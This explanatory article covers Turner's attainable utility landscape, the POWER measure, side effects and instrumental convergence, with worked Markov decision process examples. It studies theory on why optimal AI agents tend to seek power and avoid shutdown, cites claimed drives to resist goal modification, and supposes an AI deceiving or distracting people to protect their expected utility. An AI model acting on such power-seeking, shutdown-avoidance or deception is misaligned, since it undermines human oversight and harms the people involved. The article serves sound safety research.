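# Power and the attainable utility landscape: predicting agents' incentives and side effects

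## Background on agents, goals and side effects

The attainable utility landscape describes a situation by how well an agent could achieve each possible goal from there. For nearly any goal, a room with money on the table and an open door is a better starting point than a locked cell, and an observer can see this without knowing what the person inside wants. Alex Turner developed the idea with several co-authors between 2019 and 2022, mostly as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, as part of research on the safety of artificial intelligence. They wanted to know what an observer can predict about an agent by knowing its environment but not its goal.

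People may need to reason about an agent without knowing its goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) mention two such cases in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A developer may know where a system will run but not the exact form of the reward it will optimise, or someone may want to reason about future systems whose details nobody knows yet. An agent's ability doesn't reveal its goal either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, which could even be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

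In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes three ways to predict what a very intelligent agent would do. If its designers are competent, it is likely to pursue the goal they meant to give it. If it was made by copying a human mind, it is likely to have human motives, though the copying may have changed them. If neither applies, one can look for reasons to act that would arise under a wide range of goals. Turner tries to make this third approach precise enough to prove things about.

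### States, rewards and optimal value

The formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical feedback. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

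A reward function, written R, represents a goal by assigning a number to each state, with higher numbers for states that serve the goal better. Turner and his co-authors use the term "rewardless MDP" for the states, actions and transition probabilities without the reward function. This corresponds to the position of an observer who knows the whole environment but not the agent's goal.

The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much an agent values future reward. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now at γ = 0.9 and about 0.001 at γ = 0.5. An agent with γ near 1 is farsighted.

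Suppose a policy takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The value of that policy at s₀ is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

with an average over the possible paths where chance plays a part. The optimal value of R at a state is the highest value that any policy achieves from there. Turner's name for this quantity is attainable utility.

### A small branching world

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (the "power paper") uses a running example of a world with eight states, where each action has only one possible outcome. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, enter a region on the left or enter a region on the right.

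| State | Where the agent can be one step later |
|---|---|
| start | shutdown, L-entry, R-entry |
| shutdown | shutdown |
| L-entry | L-up, L-down |
| L-up | L-down |
| L-down | L-down, L-up |
| R-entry | R-up, R-down |
| R-up | R-up, R-down |
| R-down | R-down, R-up |

Shutdown is a terminal state, so the agent can never leave it. The agent also cannot return to the start or cross between the left and right regions. The regions are almost mirror images, except that the agent can stay indefinitely in either R-up or R-down on the right, but only in L-down on the left. It must leave L-up immediately, though it can return on the following step.

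If a goal gives a reward of 1 in R-up and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9, its optimal value is easiest to find by working backwards. An agent already in R-up can stay and collect 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent in R-entry collects nothing now but can reach R-up one step later, so the optimal value there is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The start is one step further back, so its optimal value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. No other plan from the start does as well. Alternating between R-up and R-down yields about 4.3 because the agent collects the reward only every second step, and going left or shutting down yields 0.

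If the reward is at L-up instead, the agent does best by repeatedly entering and leaving that state, which gives a value at the start of γ²/(1 − γ²), or about 4.3. This is only slightly more than half of what the mirror-image goal could attain, because one arrow is missing.

The discount rate can change which action is best, as well as how much that action is worth. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 per step in shutdown and 1.1 in R-up. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to shut down, which is worth 9, while going right is worth 8.91 because its reward starts a step later. At γ = 0.95, the optimal policy is to go right, which is worth about 19.9, compared with 19 for shutting down. The optimal policy changes at γ = 1/1.1, roughly 0.91. The environment and the goal are the same in both cases, so a claim about what optimal agents do is incomplete unless it specifies how farsighted they are.

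The last example also shows that shutdown has a reward like any other state, and nothing in the formalism makes an agent averse to it. If optimal policies avoid shutdown for many goals, the reason must be the structure of the environment.

### Side effects

A side effect is a change that an agent causes but that is not part of its stated task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

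In an MDP, a reward function that depends only on delivering the box assigns the same reward whether the vase is whole or broken. The robot will therefore break the vase if that saves time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a two-step detour would reduce the value of delivering the box by 19 per cent. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might still damage the furniture, hurt people in the room, or cause some other harm the designer forgot to penalize.

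The definition leaves open whether a side effect is bad. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) uses the phrase "negative side effects" only for undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. It adds that such effects can occur even when the agent's objective is legitimate and matches what the user wants, because the agent's knowledge of its surroundings is incomplete. So if a robot breaks a vase, that alone is weak evidence that somebody gave it the wrong goal.

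In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) connect side effects to the rest of the framework by observing that they interfere with other objectives. Breaking a vase interferes with every objective that involves vases, and spilling paint in a factory interferes with the many objectives that need a clean floor. Designers might therefore be able to detect damage by its effect on a broad set of goals, without listing fragile objects. The paper treats writing a reward function as a repeated game in which designers supply a function, see what the agent does and correct it. If a robot goes to the wrong place, they can fix the mistake in the next round, but if it wrecks expensive equipment, the damage also affects later rounds. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals.

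### Instrumental convergence

An agent wants its final goal for its own sake and wants other things as means to that goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival or resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. People had been stating different versions of this claim in words for more than a decade before Turner's theorems.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he is predicting default behaviour that designers may be able to prevent.

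Bostrom argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised for many final goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the simplest example. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom credits Omohundro with pioneering the topic but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though filing taxes is a fairly convergent goal, since it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals.

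These statements apply to a "wide range" of goals, but not to all goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that money and influence are less useful to an agent whose goal is to do nothing.

Bostrom's thesis also contains two claims, the first of which is supposed to imply the second. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help to realise a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

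A single reward function can represent all of that by assigning low reward to every state in which Thorstad has robbed a bank. But then robbery is not optimal for his reward function, though it may be useful for other reward functions. Getting from one claim to the other therefore depends on which reward functions agents actually have.

The branching world illustrates the gap. Take the eight simplest goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the rest, with any γ strictly between 0 and 1. Three of them make it optimal to go left, three to go right, and one to shut down. Under the goal that rewards only the start state, every move is equally good because the agent collects its reward before it moves. Staying out of shutdown is thus useful for six of the eight goals, but an observer can't infer from this count whether a particular agent, trained by particular people for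 a particular purpose, has one of those six. Turner's theorems are far more general, but they are also results about reward functions.

Researchers disagree about how much an observer gains from such results. Bales and colleagues note that the thesis could be true but irrelevant in practice if future systems develop goals that are not typical of goals in general. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. He doubts that it predicts very much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires substantive information about what the agent wants. He thinks the prediction is better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

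### How the framework developed

Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's argument intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and offered a mathematical model of it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Turner later came to the subject of power through his work on side effects, starting with the AUP paper, *Conservative Agency*, in February 2019. That July, under the name TurnTrout, he began *Reframing Impact* (2019), a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. The third post, *Deducing Impact* (2019), is dated 24 September. The sequence begins with why some events seem like a big deal to us, turns to how agents affect one another, and ends with ways to limit an agent's impact. Its middle part introduced the attainable utility landscape and the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that unaligned goals tend to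 have catastrophic optimal policies because of incentives to seek power. The power paper followed as a preprint in December 2019 and appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It defines a measure called POWER, essentially an average of attainable utilities, and proves that in environments with certain symmetries most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combines the two lines of work, with three chapters on side effects and two on power. The second chapter on power extends the theorems from optimal policies to a much wider class of decision-making procedures.

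## Attainable utility and the attainable utility landscape

Turner's posts on impact start by looking for a simple rule that explains why people treat some events as a big deal and barely notice others. *Deducing Impact* gives readers some clues and fifteen minutes to find the rule. A traffic jam matters a great deal to a late commuter and hardly at all to anyone else, so the rule must take account of what an agent wants and where it is. An exploding sun would matter to almost any agent on Earth, so some impact doesn't depend on having particular goals. Impact is also a difference from what the agent expected. Someone who grew up believing the sun was about to explode would find it enormous news that it wasn't, but the same fact has no impact on people who took it for granted.

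In the next post, *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner answers that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about their attainable utility, which is how well they can get what they want. He illustrates this with a maze in which an agent's only goal is to reach a grey tile. If the tile becomes unreachable, that is a huge setback, but the agent feels it only once it understands the maze well enough to realise what has happened.

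The phrase "how well" excludes news that changes an agent's plan without changing its prospects. A commenter called Slider raised the case of a taxi driver who doesn't mind where he goes. When the passenger gives an address, the driver's route changes, and Slider thought it natural to call that "impact". Turner replied that the driver has only learned something, since one address is as good as another to him.

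Turner's reply depends on whether the driver expects to hear the address. Suppose the fare is £20 for either of two addresses. A driver who knows he will be told the address before setting off expects £20 both before and after the passenger speaks. If the passenger has fallen asleep and the driver must guess, he expects only £10, and hearing the address after all raises that to £20. Hearing it therefore has an impact only in the second case. On Turner's account, impact also differs from the value of information, though another commenter suggested they might be the same. News of an unavoidable disaster has little value as information because nobody can act on it, but it has a huge impact because it lowers people's estimates of how well they can get what they want.

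The same commenter offered a harder case. Long ago, an alien planet contained joy and suffering that exactly cancel out by your moral standards, and you now learn that something vaporised it. You couldn't have changed anything there, and your expected utility stays the same. The commenter still found the news impactful, while Turner did not. It's hard to see how they could settle this, because Turner defines the feeling by pointing to examples, and each of them can consult only their own reactions. Turner says the examples worked for the roughly 20 people he showed them to, which is thin evidence for a claim about human psychology.

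When a reader complained that the claim seemed true by definition, Turner agreed that it was "tautological". He defended it by saying that almost all earlier writing on impact had left out the point that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. The theory is therefore more persuasive as a proposal about what safety researchers should measure than as a discovery about feelings.

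### Change in the world's physical state

Impact could instead be measured by how much the world has changed, for instance by how far its particles have moved or how many objects have become something else. Turner once held a version of this view. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he spends three minutes looking for exceptions to the rule that impact is closely related to change in the identities of objects. His list includes losing your keys, being locked in a room and failing a critical test. These events leave the person much worse off, even though objects such as the keys and the door keep their identities.

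Large physical changes can also matter to nobody. Turner's example is a rearrangement of stars that will be out of reach forever. A commenter on the post uses a pile of money as an example. If the pile is fifty steps away, it makes little difference whether it is to your left or your right, because you can walk over and get it. If it is on the Moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri also makes little difference, because you couldn't spend it anyway. Moving it from your garden to the Moon would matter to you, even though that is a much shorter distance than from the Moon to Alpha Centauri.

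Turner also argues from what happens when people change their ontology, meaning their picture of what the world is made of. He asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of, and then receiving it in their usual state of mind. He predicts that the bonus would feel the same both times, so the feeling can't depend on the details of that picture. By contrast, someone who reads a physics textbook and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles no longer knows whether anything they valued is real. Turner remembers going through such a crisis, during which he was unsure what was a big deal. He argues that if feelings of impact tracked a fixed list of physical facts, the crisis should not have affected them. This argument is weak evidence because it relies on one person's memory and a prediction about an imagined bonus, but the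 examples of the keys and the stars make a good case without it.

One commenter defended the physical view by arguing that any useful agent has an internal model of the world that will already give little weight to displaced air molecules and a lot to people. Change within that model would then be a sensible measure of impact. But the model reflects what matters for the agent's goals, which may not be what matters to the people around it. If the designers instead weight states by how much people care about reaching them, they are back to attainable utility, which Turner considers the simpler framing.

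He accepts that something physical must change for an event to have an impact, but denies that the amount of physical change determines how much the event matters.

### Value impact and objective impact

Turner distinguishes two ways an event can matter. Value impact matters to agents with goals like yours, while objective impact matters to agents in general. He illustrates the difference with the Pebblehoarders, imaginary creatures who care about piles of pebbles. Widespread human suffering is terrible by human standards but doesn't matter to a Pebblehoarder. Losing a large sum of money is bad for both, because the human could have bought a friend a gift with it and the Pebblehoarder could have bought pebbles.

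Whether an event is good or bad for "agents in general" depends on what those agents can do. In Turner's example, the ocean floods a forest, which lowers the deer's chances of survival and raises the fish's. Deer and fish both want to survive, so the opposite effects come from a difference in what they can do. With almost any goal, a deer would be worse off in the flooded forest and a fish would be better off. The flood therefore has an objective impact on both, negative for the deer and positive for the fish.

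Objective impact is thus objective only in that it depends little on the agent's goal. It still depends on the agent's abilities and location. An alien near a distant star loses nothing when our sun explodes, and settlers gain little from ore in the hills if their tools can't reach it. To judge whether an impact is objective, one has to hold the agent's situation and abilities fixed and vary what it wants. An MDP holds them fixed automatically, because the available actions and their results are part of the environment. The deer and the fish would need different MDPs because their abilities differ.

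### Visit distributions

To compare all goals at once, Turner separates what an agent can do from what it wants. A policy's visit distribution from a given starting state lists the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit t steps in the future counting as γ^t. The entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is in exactly one state at every step.

Turner's simplest example has three states. From state 1 the agent can move to state 2 or state 3, where it stays forever. The table gives the visit distributions at γ = 0.9.

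| Starting state and choice | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 2 | Visits to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, go to 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| State 1, go to 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| State 2, stay | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| State 3, stay | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The 9 is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), since the agent arrives one step late. The 10 is 1/(1 − γ).

A policy's value is the number of visits to each state multiplied by the reward there, summed over all states. If a goal gives a reward of 3 in state 2 and 2 in state 3, then going from state 1 to state 2 is worth 9 × 3 = 27, and going to state 3 is worth 9 × 2 = 18. The reward in state 1 doesn't affect the choice, because both routes visit it exactly once. As Turner derives in his dissertation, going to state 2 is optimal exactly when its reward is at least as high as that of state 3.

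The optimal value of a goal is therefore the highest total it gets from any available visit distribution. Turner and colleagues formalize the agent's options at a state as the set of visit distributions available there, written F(s). In the branching world with shutdown and two regions, the start state has eleven visit distributions and the shutdown state has one.

The size of this set is only a rough guide to how good a position is. Turner gives a small world in which state s₁ has eight visit distributions and s₃ has seven, even though an agent in s₃ can reach s₁. This happens because the set includes only policies under which the agent takes the same action every time it visits a state. Some visit distributions are also never the single best choice for any goal. In the right-hand region of the branching world, an agent could alternate forever between R-up and R-down, but it would do at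 least as well by staying in whichever has the higher reward. Removing such distributions leaves every optimal value unchanged.

### The landscape and the reconstruction theorem

The attainable utility landscape of an MDP is the set of optimal value functions for all reward functions. Each optimal value function gives the attainable utility of one goal from every state. The landscape therefore shows which states are best for a given goal, and which goals an agent is well placed to achieve from a given state. Averaging a state's attainable utility over goals leads to Turner's measure of power.

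For the three-state world at γ = 0.9, part of the landscape looks like this:

| Goal | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 in state 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of 1 in state 2 only | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Reward of 1 in state 3 only | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Value impact corresponds to a narrow change in the landscape, and objective impact to a broad one. Suppose the agent in the branching world loses its ability to stay in L-up. Measured from the start state, the attainable utility of the goal that rewards L-up falls from 8.1 to about 4.3, while the other seven single-state goals are unaffected. If something instead pushes the agent from the start state into shutdown, attainable utility falls to zero for all the goals that reward the six states in the two regions. It rises only for the shutdown goal, from 9 to 10.

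Turner proves that, when actions have deterministic outcomes, the environment, the visit distributions available at each state, and the landscape each determine the other two, except for the names of the actions and any duplicate actions that lead to the same state.

The three-state landscape shows how to recover an environment from attainable utilities. Suppose an observer has only the last table and doesn't know the discount rate or where the arrows go. In the row for state 2, the value from state 2 is 10. This is more than 1, so the agent must be able to visit state 2 again. The next highest value is 9, from state 1. Values are higher from states closer to state 2, so state 1 is the nearest other state and must be one step away. This gives γ = 9/10. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets a value of 10 by staying in state 2 forever. The value from state 3 is 0, so there is no route from state 3 to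 state 2. Repeating this for each row gives all the arrows. The observer needs only one goal per state, even though the full landscape contains infinitely many goals.

The observer can also use visit distributions. Turner sets a puzzle in which every visit distribution adds up to 4, so 1/(1 − γ) = 4 and γ = 0.75. The only distribution available from state 3 is (0, 0, 4), so the agent can never leave state 3. One distribution available from state 1 is (1, 0.75, 2.25). An agent with this distribution goes to state 2 next, because 0.75 is γ, and then stays in state 3 forever, because 2.25 is γ²/(1 − γ). The agent can't go directly from state 1 to state 3 and stay there, because (1, 0, 3) is not on the list.

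One limit on recovering the environment from the landscape is that some random actions don't affect optimal values. Suppose an agent can go to s₂, go to s₃, or flip a coin to decide between them. Flipping the coin is never better than choosing the better state, so every optimal value is the same with or without the coin flip. An observer can detect the coin flip from visit distributions, provided they know how those distributions vary with γ.

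The other limit is that the observer must know which reward function goes with which set of values. Turner gives an example with γ = 0.5 and optimal values of 1.5, 1 and 1.4 at s₁, s₂ and s₃. The agent might get a reward of 1 in s₁ and move on to s₂, since 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, or it might get a reward of 0.8 and move on to s₃, since 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.4 is also 1.5. If the observer already knows the environment, however, an optimal value function is compatible with only one reward function.

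### What the landscape adds

The landscape can be computed from the environment, so it adds no new facts, but it makes some facts much easier to see. For example, instrumental convergence appears when the best plans for many goals go through the same states, just as most trips to random places on Earth go through an airport.

Turner suggests an exercise that uses the landscape to explain ordinary events. You win the lottery, spend most of the money on a majority stake in a logging company, and two months later the company goes under. Winning improves your prospects for nearly every goal. Buying the company helps with goals that involve forests or timber, but makes it harder to do anything that needs cash quickly. When the company fails, you can no longer sell the shares, so you lose most of what the win had added to your prospects for almost any goal. Your prospects may be about the same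 as before you bought the ticket, but the collapse is still a serious blow because you had come to expect more.

Turner also uses the landscape to measure how far apart two states are, defining their attainable utility distance as the average difference in optimal value over randomly drawn goals. With rewards between 0 and 1, the distance is less than 1 if the agent can move from either state to the other in one step. In general it can be anything up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A step that the agent can immediately undo is therefore always a small change, while an irreversible one may be very large.

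Turner also claims that the landscape automatically leaves out irrelevant details about the world. This seems too strong for the landscape as he formally defines it, which covers all reward functions, including ones that depend heavily on how unreachable stars are arranged. He proves that the attainable utility distance between two different states is never zero. One can also reconstruct a deterministic environment from its landscape, which would be impossible if the landscape left anything out. The stars become irrelevant only if one excludes the goals that involve them or gives those goals very little weight. Which details are irrelevant therefore depends on the choice of goals, which the formalism doesn't specify.

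### Opportunity cost

An action has an opportunity cost when it makes an agent better able to achieve one goal and less able to achieve another. Turner shows that opportunity cost exists in a deterministic environment exactly when some state offers more than one visit distribution. If no action has an opportunity cost in such an environment, the agent never has a meaningful choice.

If some state offers more than one visit distribution, then in some state the agent can choose between two next states, a and b. Consider the goal that rewards only a. An agent in a collects its reward immediately, while an agent in b needs at least one step to reach a, so its attainable utility is at most γ times as high. The reverse holds for the goal that rewards only b. Whichever state the agent chooses, its attainable utility for one of these goals is lower than if it had chosen the other state. If every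 state offers only one visit distribution, the agent has no alternatives to give up.

Moving between states can change an agent's attainable utilities even when the agent can reverse every choice. Turner's example is a row of three states, purple, black and green from left to right, where the agent can stay in purple or green indefinitely. At γ = 0.9, the goal that rewards purple has an attainable utility of 9 from black and 8.1 from green. Stepping from black to green therefore lowers the attainable utility of that goal by a tenth, while raising that of the goal that rewards green from 9 to 10.

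Turner connects the result to the assumption that γ is less than 1, and remarks that an infinitely farsighted agent could in a sense be in more than one place at the same time. The remark fits the row of three states, where the loss from stepping to green falls to a hundredth at γ = 0.99, but not the earlier example in which states 2 and 3 are permanent. An agent that enters state 3 there loses everything it could have gained in state 2, however farsighted it is. Turner proves a version of the remark for environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the optimal average reward for each goal is the same from every state.

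### Beliefs and goals about things that don't exist

An agent that computes optimal values in an MDP knows exactly how its environment works, but people don't, and Turner's informal theory concerns what they believe they can achieve. If a thief empties your bank account overnight, you can immediately afford less, but you feel no impact until you find out. Turner accepts that attainable utility in this sense depends on an agent's beliefs and may differ from what will happen.

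This becomes a problem for anyone who wants an AI to preserve people's attainable utility. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, explained why in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns utility to variables in its own model of the world, and these needn't correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and may care whether the ghosts are happy.

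Wentworth asks what an AI should preserve for such a person. If it preserves the happiness that the person expects the ghosts to have, it can succeed by deceiving the person into believing that many ghosts are happy. It is unclear what preserving the ghosts' actual happiness would mean, because there are no ghosts and no action could affect their happiness.

Another commenter objected to the whole discussion of ontology, arguing that concepts such as "cat" and "vase" don't become meaningless when people learn more physics, because people can translate them into the new terms. This works for vases, which are arrangements of particles, but there is nothing to translate ghosts into. A third commenter suggested that people form concepts to help them get what they value and can revise them when they stop being useful. For example, landowners once owned the space above their land without a height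 limit, but the concept of ownership changed after air travel made that impractical. Perhaps the believer in ghosts could also work out what they really wanted, but the AI would then have to predict the result, which is much harder than measuring an optimal value.

Turner agreed with Wentworth and added a case in which the person's goal is real. Suppose a driver is heading for a cliff and would realise it after a few more seconds of thought. Realising this would sharply lower the driver's estimate of their own prospects, so an AI that protects that estimate has a reason to distract them. Turner concluded that the formal definitions weren't yet good enough to use as an AI's explicit objective.

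The objection doesn't affect the theorems about MDPs, where goals are defined over the real states of the environment, but it does mean we can't apply the theorems to people just by replacing optimal value with what a person expects to achieve. Attainable utility preservation tries to avoid this problem by measuring changes in the AI's own abilities, so the AI doesn't need a model of what people believe.

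## Power as average attainable utility

Losing a large sum of money makes most goals harder to achieve, and people would ordinarily call it a loss of power. Turner and colleagues express this idea as a formula. Citing Faridun Sattarov's book *Power and Technology*, they start from the dispositional view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent can have this ability without using it, just as a glass can be fragile without breaking.

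One could instead define power causally, by whether an agent's actions are necessary or sufficient for a wide range of outcomes. In a short talk under his forum name, TurnTrout, Turner prefers to define it as the agent's average ability to optimise many different goals. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he supports this by pointing out that the French word *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power". This is only weak evidence, since people also talk about having power over somebody, which ability alone doesn't capture. An MDP has a single agent, so it can't represent power over somebody unless other agents are added to the model.

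### From average optimal value to POWER

Each optimal value is for a single goal. Averaging over goals requires a probability distribution over reward functions, which determines how much each goal counts. The average optimal value of a state s is E[V\*(s, γ)], where V\* is the optimal value for one goal and E is the average over goals.

Most of the worked examples use the uniform distribution, in which each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. This distribution has the maximum entropy of any over that range, so using it assumes as little as possible about which states a goal rewards.

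Average optimal value has two defects as a measure of power. The first is that it includes R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. Under the uniform distribution, this adds 1/2 to every state's value and doesn't change their ranking. But if most goals gave one state a high reward, that state's measured power would be higher just because the agent was already there.

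The other defect is that average optimal value usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For the shutdown state it is 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, although a shut-down agent has no more control over its future at γ = 0.999 than at γ = 0.9.

Turner and his co-authors fix both problems with this definition:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ rescales these weights so that they add up to 1. POWER is therefore the weighted average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onwards, averaged over goals. Earlier steps count for more. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

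### POWER in the branching world

An agent in shutdown stays there forever and receives the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2 under the uniform distribution, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2 at every discount rate.

An agent in R-down can stay there or move to R-up and stay there, so from the next step on, it can collect the higher of the two rewards at every step. The higher of two independent uniform numbers averages 2/3, which is the POWER of R-down. R-up and R-entry have the same POWER because the agent has the same choice from each.

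L-down is harder because the agent can't stay in L-up. If L-down has the higher reward, the agent stays put. If L-up has the higher reward, the agent does best by alternating, so it collects the higher reward on the first step, the reward of L-down on the second, and so on. In both cases, it collects the higher of the two rewards on odd steps and the reward of L-down on even steps. These average 2/3 and 1/2, and an even step counts γ times as much as the odd step before it, so

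POWER(L-down, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.588 at γ = 0.9.

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shutdown | 5.00 | 50.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L-down | 5.79 | 58.29 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| R-down | 6.50 | 66.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Both measures rank the states in the same order, but only POWER can be sensibly compared across discount rates. Because the left region is missing an arrow, the agent loses roughly half of the advantage that R-down has over shutdown.

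L-up has slightly less POWER than L-down because the agent has no choice about its next move there. Turner gives a general rule for such delays. If an agent must make k forced moves before it reaches a state with POWER p, its initial POWER is (1 − γ^k)/2 + γ^k × p under the uniform distribution. For L-up, where k is 1, this is about 0.579 at γ = 0.9. A distant choice adds much more POWER when the agent is farsighted. At the start of a ten-step corridor leading to R-entry, the agent's POWER would be about 0.558 at γ = 0.9 and 0.651 at γ = 0.99.

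In larger worlds, one can estimate POWER by drawing random goals, solving the MDP for each and averaging the results. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Turner's bound on the sampling error implies that about 740 goals are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. That number doesn't depend on the size of the world, though solving for each goal takes longer in a larger one.

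### The value of an extra option

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of n terminal states, where it will stay forever. For each goal it picks the one with the highest reward, so its POWER is the average of the highest of n uniform random numbers. The highest is below x only if all n of them are, which has probability xⁿ. Its average is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

One option gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and ten give 10/11. This is because n random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the highest point lies one piece below the top.

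If some terminal states take longer to reach than others, the rule holds only in the limit as γ approaches 1, where the delay stops mattering. In that limit, an agent at the start of the branching world can settle in shutdown, L-down, R-up or R-down. These four options alone would give it a POWER of 4/5. Its actual POWER is about 0.808, because alternating between L-up and L-down is better than any of them for some goals.

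Each additional option adds less POWER than the one before. The second adds 1/6 and the eleventh adds 1/132. An agent with a hundred options has only about 9 per cent more POWER than an agent with ten.

This pattern depends heavily on the uniform distribution, under which an average state is half as good as the best possible one. Suppose instead that each state independently has a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gives nothing. One option then gives a POWER of 0.01, ten give about 0.096 and a hundred give about 0.63. Having many options is far more valuable when goals are hard to satisfy. So n/(n + 1) is useful for ranking positions in small examples, but not for estimating in general how much more powerful one agent is than another.

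### Discounting, limits and reversible moves

The formula for POWER can't be used directly at γ = 0, because it divides by γ, or at γ = 1, because the optimal value can be infinite. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ, meaning that a change in γ changes POWER by at most a fixed multiple of the change in γ. This lets them define POWER at both ends as a limit. At γ = 0 it is the average of the best reward available on the next step, and at γ = 1 it is the average of the best long-run reward per step. For L-down, these averages are 2/3 and 7/12. Continuity also means that if one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still has more at discount rates close enough to 1.

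The order of two states by POWER can nevertheless reverse as γ changes. Turner gives an example in which an agent at s₁ can choose between two states on its first step and three on its second, and then gets stuck in a single state. An agent at s₂ goes around a five-step loop in which it has one, three, two, one and one states to choose from. At γ = 0.1, s₁ has more POWER, with about 0.67 against 0.52. At γ = 0.9, s₂ has more, with 0.59 against 0.54, because the loop keeps returning the agent to states where it has a choice.

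Turner argues that the ranking eventually stops changing as γ approaches 1. In his proof, he infers from Lipschitz continuity that the difference in POWER between two states changes sign only finitely many times. But Lipschitz continuous functions can change sign infinitely often, so the proof has a gap, although the result may well be true.

POWER is at most the average, across goals, of the highest reward in the environment, because the agent can't do better for any goal than to receive that reward at every step. A state attains this bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and can stay in every state. In an eight-state world with uniform rewards, the bound is 8/9. If rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state, POWER is also at least the average reward of a single state. Shutdown has this minimum POWER, as does any other state from which the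 agent has no meaningful choices.

Moves that the agent can immediately undo change POWER very little. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. An agent in the worse state can move to the better one and follow the best plan from there, so it loses at most one step's worth of reward, which has little weight when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.9, the difference between L-up and L-down is about 0.009, well within the bound of 0.1. Moving from the start to shutdown also takes one step, but the agent can't go back, so the bound doesn't apply. As γ approaches 1, the drop in POWER from that move approaches about 0.31.

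If the agent can get from every state to every other state, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1, however long the journeys take. This is strange if POWER is meant to match the ordinary meaning of the word. Someone who loses a fortune and could rebuild it over forty years has lost no POWER at γ = 1. The result is more reasonable at a lower γ, because the forty-year delay then reduces POWER.

### The choice of goals

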